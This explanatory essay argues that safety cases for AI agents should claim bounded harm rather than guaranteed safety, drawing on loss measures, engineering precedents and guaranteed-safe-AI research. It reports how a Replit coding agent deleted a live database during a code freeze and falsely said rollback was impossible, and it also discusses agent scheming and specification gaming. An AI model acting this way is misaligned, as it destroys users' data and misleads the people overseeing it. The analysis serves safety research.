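# Safety cases that claim bounded harm instead of guaranteed safety for AI agents

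## What a safety case is and what it can claim about an AI agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft and offshore oil platforms, and in recent years AI developers and governments have taken up the idea. The systems they now have to judge include AI agents, which pursue a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending payments or changing files. Nobody can yet prove that an agent will always act correctly, so some researchers propose safety cases that argue only that the harm will stay below a stated limit, whatever the agent does.

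An incident in July 2025 shows how much these two conclusions differ. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters that failed to stop the agent from making changes during the freeze. The agent's output also stated that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On 20 July he tried to freeze the code again, and the agent broke that freeze too.

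Whether the agent will obey is a separate question from how much damage it could do if it does not. Lemkin's eleven warnings all concerned obedience, while the possible damage depended on how Replit had built its platform. SaaStr regards the agent's direct access to the live database as the biggest problem. The agent had this access because development work and live use shared a single database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The most the agent could destroy was therefore the whole database, and that limit was set before anybody typed a warning.

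Replit's main repair addressed the second question. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, and according to Replit's current documentation the agent cannot modify the live one. He also announced a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubted it would enforce a freeze. Like any limit on harm, the separation has conditions. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live database when the user publishes the app, although Replit flags those that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. For most apps, the agent can also read live data through a read-only copy, so the separation limits the destruction of data but not its disclosure. An app may also use another database the user has connected, which Replit's separation does not protect.

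### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

The usual definition of a safety case, from the British Ministry of Defence, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a particular use and setting. The definition appears in the ministry's Defence Standard 00-056 and in its online guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024).

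*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, such as "the agent cannot modify the live database". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a test result or a record of permission settings. An argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is the part most easily left out. For example, a log of 500 failed attempts to write to the live database is evidence, but it supports the claim only if there is also an argument that those attempts covered every route by which the agent could reach the database.

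*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's sketch of a case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the scope covers who has access, which safeguards are running, and how much further improvement in the model's abilities the developer has allowed for. Once the model improves beyond that margin, the developer has to write a new case. The paper also sets the burden of proof, so that a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe.

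Safety cases come from the nuclear industry. Britain's Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 created a licensing regime that required them, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the same year. Other industries followed after the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced many detailed rules with general goals. Regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore oil installations, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators who had previously shown that they followed the rulebook now had to argue that their own plants were safe. Engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they take the system out of service, a practice that Feakins and colleagues find missing from much of the work on frontier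 AI.

A worked example shows how a top claim splits into subclaims. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, invent a company called RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants a coding agent to write some of their software. The top claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim then divides by cause:

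| Source of unacceptable harm | Chance must stay below |
|---|---|
| Any source (the top claim) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| No human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| of which: mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| of which: scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |

Scheming here means the agent covertly and intentionally pursues an aim other than the company's. The two bottom rows add to 1 in 20,000, and the malice branch brings the total to 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues justify adding the figures by stipulating that every harm scenario belongs to exactly one branch.

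The branches can overlap without invalidating the sum, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Counting a scenario in two branches only makes the total too cautious. The argument fails if a scenario is missing from every branch. For example, the agent might introduce a fault by mistake, and a resentful employee might notice and exploit it. The people who assess mistakes may leave this to the people who assess malice, and vice versa. Barrett and colleagues concede that they have not yet tested their rule on such mixed cases. Their example is also incomplete, since they leave the malice and mistake branches to separate safety cases, and much of the evidence for the scheming branch does not exist yet. Even so, splitting the argument into branches shows readers where to look for the gap.

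### What "safe" means

RobotCorp's top claim allows for some harm, which is normal. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI. He places this definition in a tradition of thinking about acceptable risk, citing William Lowrance's work from 1976. His reason is that complex technologies are rarely absolutely safe. Safety cases have only ever had to show that people could accept the remaining risk, not that there would be no harm.

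The definition relies on a few older terms. A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm; in Lemkin's case it was an agent with write access to live data. Severity is how bad the harm is. The same command can remove a database for an hour or permanently, and the permanent loss is far more severe. Risk combines severity with likelihood, in the simplest version by multiplying them. Harm traditionally meant injury, followed by damage to property, and later also included psychological and environmental harm. Many of the things an office agent can damage, such as records, money and private information, are marginal in that tradition, so a safety case for an agent has to state which of these losses it counts as harm.

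A safety score that multiplies the frequency of violations by their severity can hide rare but severe harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's safety as 1 minus the product of how often it violates a constraint and how severe its violations are on average, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 10 percent of its tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 2.5 percent, though most database owners would not consider them equally safe. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still look fine in that average.

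In Habli's view, whether a risk is acceptable depends on whom one asks and what they would gain or give up, not on a calculation. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Lemkin could decide what he was willing to risk on an experiment, but the executives whose records were in his database had no such choice.

Safety cases still need a threshold, and proposed thresholds differ widely. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues call it unacceptable for a model to have a 1 in 10 million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. RobotCorp's threshold covers far smaller harms and allows a far higher chance of them. Under the ASEMS guidance, every identified risk must be both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so staying under a threshold is not enough by itself.

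### Two top claims

The top-level claim in a safety case for an agent could be either "the agent will behave correctly" or "the agent's harm cannot exceed X over period T under assumptions A".

A claim that an agent behaves correctly needs a definition of "correctly". In a conventional safety case, engineers start from a specification and check the system against it. Lee and colleagues point out that generative and agentic AI systems lack this starting point. Developers train a model and then discover what it can do, and its behaviour varies with the prompt. The company that runs an agent also often rents the model from a supplier who may update it without notice. So a reader needs to know which version and which situations the claim covers, and who decided which actions count as correct.

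A developer can be 95 percent confident that an agent breaks a given rule in fewer than 1 task in 10,000 if the agent completes about 30,000 test tasks without a violation, provided the tasks are independent of one another and resemble the real ones. Reaching that number is feasible for many agents, but meeting those conditions is much harder because users ask for things that no tester thought of and a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. Developers also cannot count on better models alone to solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose noticeably faster.

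The bounded claim raises different questions about X and T. X may be an absolute ceiling or, as at RobotCorp, a level of harm that the agent will exceed only with a small probability. Either way, the reader should ask which harms X includes and who suffers them. A limit on deleted records doesn't limit how many are leaked. For T, the reader should ask what period and how many agents the limit covers. A limit of $100 a day permits a loss of $36,500 a year, and twenty agents with that limit can lose $730,000 a year. The harm may also occur after the period in which the agent acts. RobotCorp's claim covers what the agent does in three months, but Barrett and colleagues count the resulting harm over the whole lifetime of the products that contain its code.

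Most of the work in a safety case is in establishing its assumptions, A. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an example of a limit that an operator can read before the agent starts. The software sets a maximum number of attempts for each step of a job and a maximum number of repairs for the whole job. A repair sends finished work back after a later failure. With three steps, four attempts each and two repairs, the total cannot exceed 3 × 4 × (2 + 1) = 36 attempts. The approach is attractive because the calculation uses no facts about the model, so the limit is the same however capable the model is. But the calculation does assume that the software enforces the numbers. When Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own work, they found six places where they had declared a bound that nothing enforced.

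The bounded claim shifts the need to show correct behavior from the model to the mechanism that limits it, which is usually smaller and easier to inspect. Nuclear regulators already expect something similar. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) requires a case to identify all the limits and conditions that safety depends on, and inspectors are to seek assurance that the operator can trace each one to the actual plant.

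A bound can also be sound but too high to be useful. In July 2025, Replit could have truthfully written that the most its agent would destroy was a customer's entire database. Few customers would have accepted that bound, but stating it would have given them the chance to refuse.

The assumptions also deserve suspicion because they can reintroduce a reliance on the agent's good behaviour. Replit's current limit relies partly on a user approving or rejecting each change that could remove live data. If the user decides based on the agent's explanation, the limit again depends on that explanation being true, and Lemkin's agent gave him a false one about the rollback.

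## What it means to put a limit on harm

The claim that an agent's harm cannot exceed X over a period T means little unless the reader knows what kind of number X is. Engineers, insurers and bankers use at least five different quantities to limit or summarise losses, and their values for the same agent can differ by a factor of several million.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, such as issuing refunds, and each action fails with probability 0.001, independently of the others. A failure usually costs $100, but 1 failure in 10,000 costs $1 million. Let L be the total loss on one day.

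| Quantity | Definition | Value for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | A figure that L never exceeds, whatever the agent does, as long as the limiting mechanism works | $1 billion |
| Probability bound | An upper limit on the chance that L reaches a chosen size | At most 1 in 10,000 for a loss of $1 million or more |
| Expected loss | The average of L, with each possible loss weighted by its probability | About $200 |
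| Value at risk at 99 percent | The smallest figure that L stays at or below on at least 99 percent of days | $400 |
| Expected shortfall at 99 percent | The average of L over the worst 1 percent of days | About $10,400 |

The agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and each fails with probability 0.001, so it fails once a day on average. A failure costs $100 with probability 0.9999 and $1,000,000 with probability 0.0001, which makes the expected loss $199.99 a day. The agent fails at most three times on 98.1 percent of days and at most four times on 99.6 percent, so the 99th percentile loss is four ordinary failures, or $400. The expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1 percent of days. A million-dollar failure happens on about 1 day in 10,000, or one hundredth of those worst days, and so adds $10,000 to the shortfall. The ordinary bad days add about $440. The hard cap is the loss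 if all 1,000 actions fail at $1,000,000 each.

A supplier who calls this agent's daily losses "bounded" could mean a bound of $400 or of $1 billion. Only the $1 billion figure limits how much the agent can lose in a day, because it will lose more than $400 on about one day in 270.

### The evidence behind each figure

The hard cap requires evidence that no single action can cost more than $1 million and that something outside the model stops the agent after 1,000 actions. Engineers separately grade how rarely that mechanism must fail, using safety integrity levels. The cap requires no knowledge of how often the agent fails, but it therefore doesn't show how likely a loss is. A careful agent and a reckless one with the same permissions have the same cap. At the stated failure rates, the chance of losing $1 billion in a day is 1 in 10 to the power of 7,000, but this assumes the actions fail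 independently. If the agent followed a single malicious instruction 1,000 times, that figure would be meaningless, though the cap would still hold.

Estimating the expected loss requires a failure rate and an average cost per failure, and rare losses are hard to observe. Half of the $200 expected loss comes from an event that happens about once in 27 years. An operator who kept perfect records for a year would have a 96 percent chance of never seeing it, and would probably estimate the expected loss at about $100. The average also doesn't show how the losses are spread. Losing $200 every day and losing $730,000 once in ten years have the same expected loss, but a small company might survive only the daily losses.

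RobotCorp's earlier claim that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000 is a probability bound. Supporting such a bound for rare events takes a lot of testing. A limit of 1 in 10 million on million-dollar failures would require about 30 million clean actions, by the same calculation that earlier gave 30,000 clean test tasks, and this agent would need 82 years to perform them. Some theorems instead derive probability bounds from assumptions about the agent. A probability bound also doesn't limit how large the loss can be once it exceeds the chosen size.

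Value at risk uses the same curve in the other direction, giving the loss for a fixed chance. It is fairly easy to estimate because a year or two of daily records contains several days near the 99th percentile. But it does not depend on the size of losses beyond that point. If the rare failure cost $1 billion instead of $1 million, this agent's value at risk would still be $400.

Banks used value at risk to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, criticized the measure in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), partly because it cannot capture "tail risk", the risk of rare and very large losses. Rules based on value at risk had also given banks an incentive to take on such risk. A trader who sells insurance against a rare disaster earns a little on most days, and the loss from the disaster lies beyond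 the percentile that the regulator checks. The committee proposed using expected shortfall instead, calculated at 97.5 percent and calibrated to a period of severe market stress. The final standard kept the change, according to BIS's *Revised market risk framework*. A developer who had to keep an agent's value at risk under $500 would have the same incentive to accept a risk of rare, very large losses.

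Expected shortfall does count the rare failure, so estimating it requires evidence about rare failures, which is the hardest to get. It also averages very unequal daily losses. This agent will hardly ever lose close to $10,400 in a day, because on a bad day it loses either several hundred dollars or more than a million. Expected shortfall also depends on the chosen percentage, and at the Basel Committee's 97.5 percent it is about $4,400 for the same agent.

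Three of the figures also depend on whether failures happen one at a time or together. Suppose the agent works perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day every action fails because a supplier has changed the format of a price field. The average failure rate is still 0.001 and the expected loss is still $200. But the value at risk falls to zero, and the expected shortfall nearly doubles to about $20,000. Someone who looked only at value at risk would conclude that the agent had become safer. The Basel Committee similarly warned that a portfolio's diversification benefits can disappear in times of stress.

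### Period, population, harms and bearers

A limit on harm also has to state the period it covers, because each of these numbers changes with the period. Over a year, the original agent has a 3.6 percent chance of at least one million-dollar failure. Because that chance is more than 1 percent, the agent's annual value at risk at 99 percent is about $1.04 million. Multiplying the daily value at risk by 365 would give $146,000, about a seventh of the correct figure.

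Similarly, with twenty such agents working independently, the chance of at least one million-dollar failure within the year rises to 52 percent. A regulator has to consider the agents used by every customer of the same supplier.

Changing which harms are counted can change the figures even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the million-dollar failure is a leak of customers' records, and the operator counts only the money it pays out itself. It can then report an expected daily loss of $100 and a hard cap of $100,000. Both figures are correct for the operator, but they leave out the losses that customers bear, and the customers may not know this. A contract that limits the operator's liability also lowers its reported losses without reducing the harm. A bound should also state whether it counts losses before or after refunds and repairs, because this affects how much each action counts against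 an action budget.

### Chemical plants, drones and robots

Engineers were limiting consequences in this way long before AI agents existed. In 1978 the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz published *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*, a paper that drew lessons from the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works. Plants usually controlled a large hazard by adding protective systems, but Kletz argued for reducing the hazard itself, an approach he later called inherent safety. A designer can keep a smaller stock of a dangerous substance, which limits how much can escape whatever the operators do. The designer can also replace the substance with a safer one, use it in a milder form such as a dilute solution, or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong.

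The idea applies fairly directly to agents. An agent can work on a copy of a database instead of the original, or pay from an account that holds $500 instead of the company's main account. However, the term "inherently safer" is easily defined too broadly. New Jersey requires chemical plants to review inherently safer technologies, and its definition includes active and procedural controls, which work only if equipment responds or people follow the procedure. Instructing an agent not to spend more than $500 is a procedural control, whereas giving it an account with $500 and no overdraft is inherent safety in Kletz's sense.

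The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits the injury that small drones may cause when they fly over people. Its rule, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021), has four categories, and eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021) gives the text in force. A Category 1 drone weighs at most 0.55 pounds (about 250 grams), including anything it carries. A Category 2 drone may be heavier, but its impact must injure a person less severely than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of kinetic energy. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) and compensates by restricting where the drone flies. It may not fly over open-air assemblies, and elsewhere it must either stay within a closed or restricted site where people know that a drone may pass overhead, or avoid sustained flight over anyone who is neither taking part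 in the operation nor under cover. All three categories forbid exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

A Category 4 drone can fly over people without meeting an injury limit if it has an airworthiness certificate and its operating limitations allow it. Some commenters had objected that the FAA's proposal paid too little attention to drones' reliability, and the agency agreed that demonstrated reliability was an alternative path. The rule therefore allows either of the two top claims that a safety case for an agent could make, and requires different evidence for each. The two paths overlap somewhat, since drones in Categories 2 and 3 must also be free of safety defects. Applicants in those categories must show by test, analysis or inspection that the drone meets the injury limit, using a method the FAA has accepted.

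The weight limit in Category 1 shows the risk of capping something that only correlates with harm. A drone of exactly 0.55 pounds carries 11 foot-pounds of energy at about 24 miles an hour. Boeing asked the FAA to add an energy limit, but the current rule has none for this category. The omission may matter little in practice, because a light drone that crumples transfers less energy than a rigid object. The injury limits also apply to one impact at a time. The FAA thought it unnecessary to restrict flights by population density, so the limits do not cap how many people a fleet of drones could hit.

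For robots that work beside people, the limits concern force. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's statutory accident insurers, assumes that collisions in such a workplace cannot be ruled out, so the strain on the person must be low and tolerable. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 of 2016 set numerical limits, and the 2025 revision of the robot standard ISO 10218-2 kept them unchanged, according to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Many of the limits come from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which touch becomes painful at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a maximum of 65 newtons for the face, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 140 newtons for the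 chest, hands and fingers. During the first half second of a collision, the limit for the back of the hand is 280 newtons.

A simple model converts the force limit into a speed limit. It treats the body part as a spring with stiffness k and the robot as a mass m that arrives at speed v. If the hand cannot move away, the spring has to absorb all of the robot's kinetic energy, mv²/2. A spring that pushes back with force F has stored the energy F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest permissible speed:

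v = F / √(k × m)

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) applies this calculation to the UR10e, a common robot arm. Its moving parts weigh about 30 kilograms, and the specification counts half of that. With k at 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm may move at 0.26 metres per second under the 280-newton limit and 0.13 metres per second under the 140-newton limit. The calculation does not depend on the robot's program or the reason for the collision.

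The result is only as accurate as the model, which can make the permitted speed too low or too high. Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions with three robots and found that in some cases a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed without exceeding the force limits. Zanella and colleagues point out that counting half the moving mass can also underestimate an arm's effective mass in certain postures, which makes the permitted speed too high. The tool matters too, because a sharp gripper concentrates the force on a smaller area. The 2025 standard therefore lets companies describe only a particular application as collaborative, never a robot by itself. It also limits whom the bound covers by excluding places that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025).

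An agent's harm bound likewise applies to a model together with its tools, its permissions and the people around it. Harm is harder to bound for software, though, partly because the number of records leaked is a poor measure of the harm. Joules and newtons have a measured relation to injury, but one leaked password can do more damage than a million leaked shoe sizes. The contents of a chemical tank also don't grow on their own, whereas an agent that finds a password may gain access to accounts that nobody included in the inventory.

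### Why a severity score is not a bound

Rabanser and colleagues bring the idea of limited consequences into the testing of AI agents. They use "safety" narrowly, to mean that the severity of an agent's failures is bounded, and they measure it with two scores:

- Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent violates no constraint.
- Harm severity is 1 minus the average severity weight of the tasks that do contain a violation. Each such task counts with its worst violation.

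The safety score described earlier combines how often an agent makes mistakes with how severe they are. Keeping the two separate helps because an agent that often makes trivial mistakes needs a different remedy from one that rarely makes mistakes but deletes a database when it does.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. On τ-bench they looked for unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts of money, skipped identity checks and cases where customers talked the agent out of its policy. Recent frontier models committed these violations markedly less often than older ones. Wrong charges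 and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Most violations were of low to moderate severity, and severe ones were rare.

These results are encouraging, but they do not establish an upper limit on harm. Each model ran 26 tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if a model committed no severe violations in those runs, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. That figure also assumes 130 independent tasks, when the study repeated the same 26. The study did not test deliberate attacks either, which a hard cap on harm would have to withstand.

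The severity weights also compress the losses. Suppose the refund agent from the worked example took this test, with its $100 failures weighted 0.25 (low severity) and its million-dollar failures weighted 1 (high severity). Its harm severity score would be 0.749925, compared with 0.75 if it had no million-dollar failures. No benchmark could detect that difference, even though the million-dollar failures double the expected loss and raise the hard cap by a factor of 10,000.

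Another language model, GPT-4o, reads the record of each task and rates the severity of every error from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a judge has its own reliability problems. The conversion into weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions describe scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula gives these scores the medium weight of 0.5.

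More basically, the formula does not match the definition. In the engineering tradition that the paper draws on, harm is bounded when even the worst case is acceptable, but the score is an average over the violations that occurred. Rabanser and colleagues argue, plausibly, that severity testing could have exposed the Replit agent's capacity for irreversible deletion before its release. That is a good reason to run such tests, but passing them does not change the agent's permissions. On τ-bench, for example, one violation is refunding more than the customer paid. A lower violation rate makes this less frequent, whereas a refund tool that checks each request against the payment record and rejects any excess would limit the loss on every refund, however often the model gets the amount wrong.

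## What can be proved: safe behaviour, or only a limit on harm

A programmer can prove mathematically that a refund tool will reject every request above the recorded payment, because the tool is a small program. It is much harder to prove that the agent using the tool will treat customers well. Some researchers still want to prove claims of that kind. Others have proved weaker theorems, which only put upper limits on the average harm from an agent's actions or on the probability that they cause harm.

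### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious programme is guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

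| Component | What it must deliver | For an agent that answers customers and issues refunds |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The consequences of each possible output, including every effect the specification mentions | How the payment system handles a request, and what customers do after reading a message |
| Safety specification | A mathematical statement of the acceptable effects | No refund exceeds the payment, and no message misleads a customer |
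| Verifier | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation | A certificate that an output breaks neither rule |

In Dalrymple and colleagues' design, the verifier checks each output before it takes effect and so does not have to analyse the agent's neural network. This answers one objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he points out that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools.

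The other two components, the world model and the specification, are harder to produce for some tasks than others. In one of the paper's examples, an AI translates programs from C into Rust. Its world model needs little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do, and its specification is that the Rust program does the same thing as the C program without certain security flaws. In another example, an agent proposes ways to stabilise the climate, which requires a model of the climate under each intervention. Most office agents fall in between, since they use well-documented software but deal with people.

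### Modelling people and institutions

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk to software, so perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk. He adds that for a chatbot that might spread disinformation, a modeller would not even know whose minds to model, because anyone might receive the text.

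Dalrymple and colleagues concede that an accurate, readable model of human behaviour would amount to a very general AI. They suggest listing the things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them. Nora Ammann, a co-author, defends this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proof needs a model that never rules out something that can happen. Such a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

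A verifier can prove some claims even if the model lets customers send any request at all, for example that no refund exceeds the payment. But if the model also lets customers respond to any message in any way, a customer in it might empty their savings account after reading a polite greeting, so the verifier cannot certify any message as harmless. To exclude such reactions, the modeller needs to know some psychology. A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound model of that kind, and I know of no answer in the proposal.

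 Without such knowledge, the provable claims are mostly limits on what the agent's tools can do, such as hard caps.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability over 1,000 steps is only 37 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require an ε of about 1 in 100,000, and no proof can establish that ε is that low, because ε describes how well the model fits the world.

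Guarantees that cover a shorter period are easier to obtain. Ammann describes a design in which a verifier shows only that, for the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which a simpler backup controller can recover. If the verifier cannot show this, the backup takes over. The design suits a machine that can slow down or land, but not an agent that has just emailed a customer list to a stranger, because the backup cannot undo the disclosure.

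Hatfield-Dodds objects more broadly that the framework shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather analyse the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage in a safety case, because reviewers need specific claims to challenge, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

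### Incomplete specifications

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

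An agent may satisfy a measurable substitute for harm without preventing the harm itself. If the specification for a customer-service agent counts complaints as harm, the agent can satisfy it by making the complaint form hard to find. This is an example of Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure). Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the problem, because most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit several different sets of preferences.

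Ammann replies that a specification need not capture everything people want. It can name the states a particular system must avoid, and AI tools can search for cases the specification's writers overlooked. Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of narrow guarantees, including a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

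The same paper also imagines an agent that verifies whether the risk that any given DNA sequence will be used harmfully is below a set limit. Dickson objects that this would require simulating a virus in a human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. His objection is strong against this general version but weak against a machine that refuses a fixed list of sequences. That machine, however, would not protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

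### The programme in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, runs a £59 million programme on guaranteed safe AI called Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

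Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway, as he explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The £18 million went to tools for modelling and verification. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for applications in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

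ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics. Still, the programme now starts with software, where its critics also expect formal methods to be useful. A programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, is a good precedent. Its verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. The world model remains an obstacle there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety among its research areas but describes verifiable models of an AI's effects as challenging to construct.

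### What cheap proofs change

AI has made formal proofs much easier to produce. A small program, the proof checker, can check a formal proof step by step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. An untrusted AI can therefore write a proof too long for anyone to read, and people need to trust only the checker and its axioms. A proof is also harder to game than a set of tests, because it has to cover every case.

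Somebody still has to decide what to prove. Suppose an AI proves that a payment program never approves more than $500 a day. The proof does not establish that $500 is an acceptable loss, or that the agent has no other way to spend money, such as a credit card saved in a browser. The company might also be running a different version of the program from the one that was verified. Even verified software depends on its hardware, and attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the chips' physical properties.

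In Ammann's words, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs multiply. AI can help with these too, for example by finding a case where two draft specifications give different answers. People then have to decide which answer is right. If they choose the wrong specification, a proof checker will still accept a valid proof that the system meets it.

Proofs that take little effort therefore help most where the specification is short and concerns only software, such as "the program never approves more than $500 a day" rather than "the agent never misleads a customer". This favours safety cases that claim bounded harm, since they depend on a limiting mechanism that somebody can specify in a few lines. Attempting a formal proof could also expose declared limits that nothing enforces, like the six that Bhardwaj and colleagues found in their own work.

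### Quantilizers: a limit on expected cost

A theorem by Jessica Taylor limits the expected harm from an agent's actions without requiring a definition of harm. Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. She started from the problem that an agent which always takes the highest-scoring action may do great damage if the score leaves something out. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash.

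Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, chooses at random among good actions. It needs a utility function that scores actions, a base distribution γ and a fraction q. The base distribution assigns a probability γ(a) to each action a, for example the probability that a careful employee would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and selects from the top until the selected actions have a combined base probability of q. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would take the total above q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. With q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution, and as q shrinks it behaves more like a maximizer.

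The theorem is that, for any cost c(a) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

The proof is short. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. The selected actions have a total base probability of q, so dividing each one's probability by q makes them add up to 1. Hence Q(a) equals γ(a)/q for an action that is fully selected, less than that for an action at the cut-off, and zero for the rest. In every case Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) preserves the inequality because c(a) is not negative, and adding up over all actions gives

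Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a).

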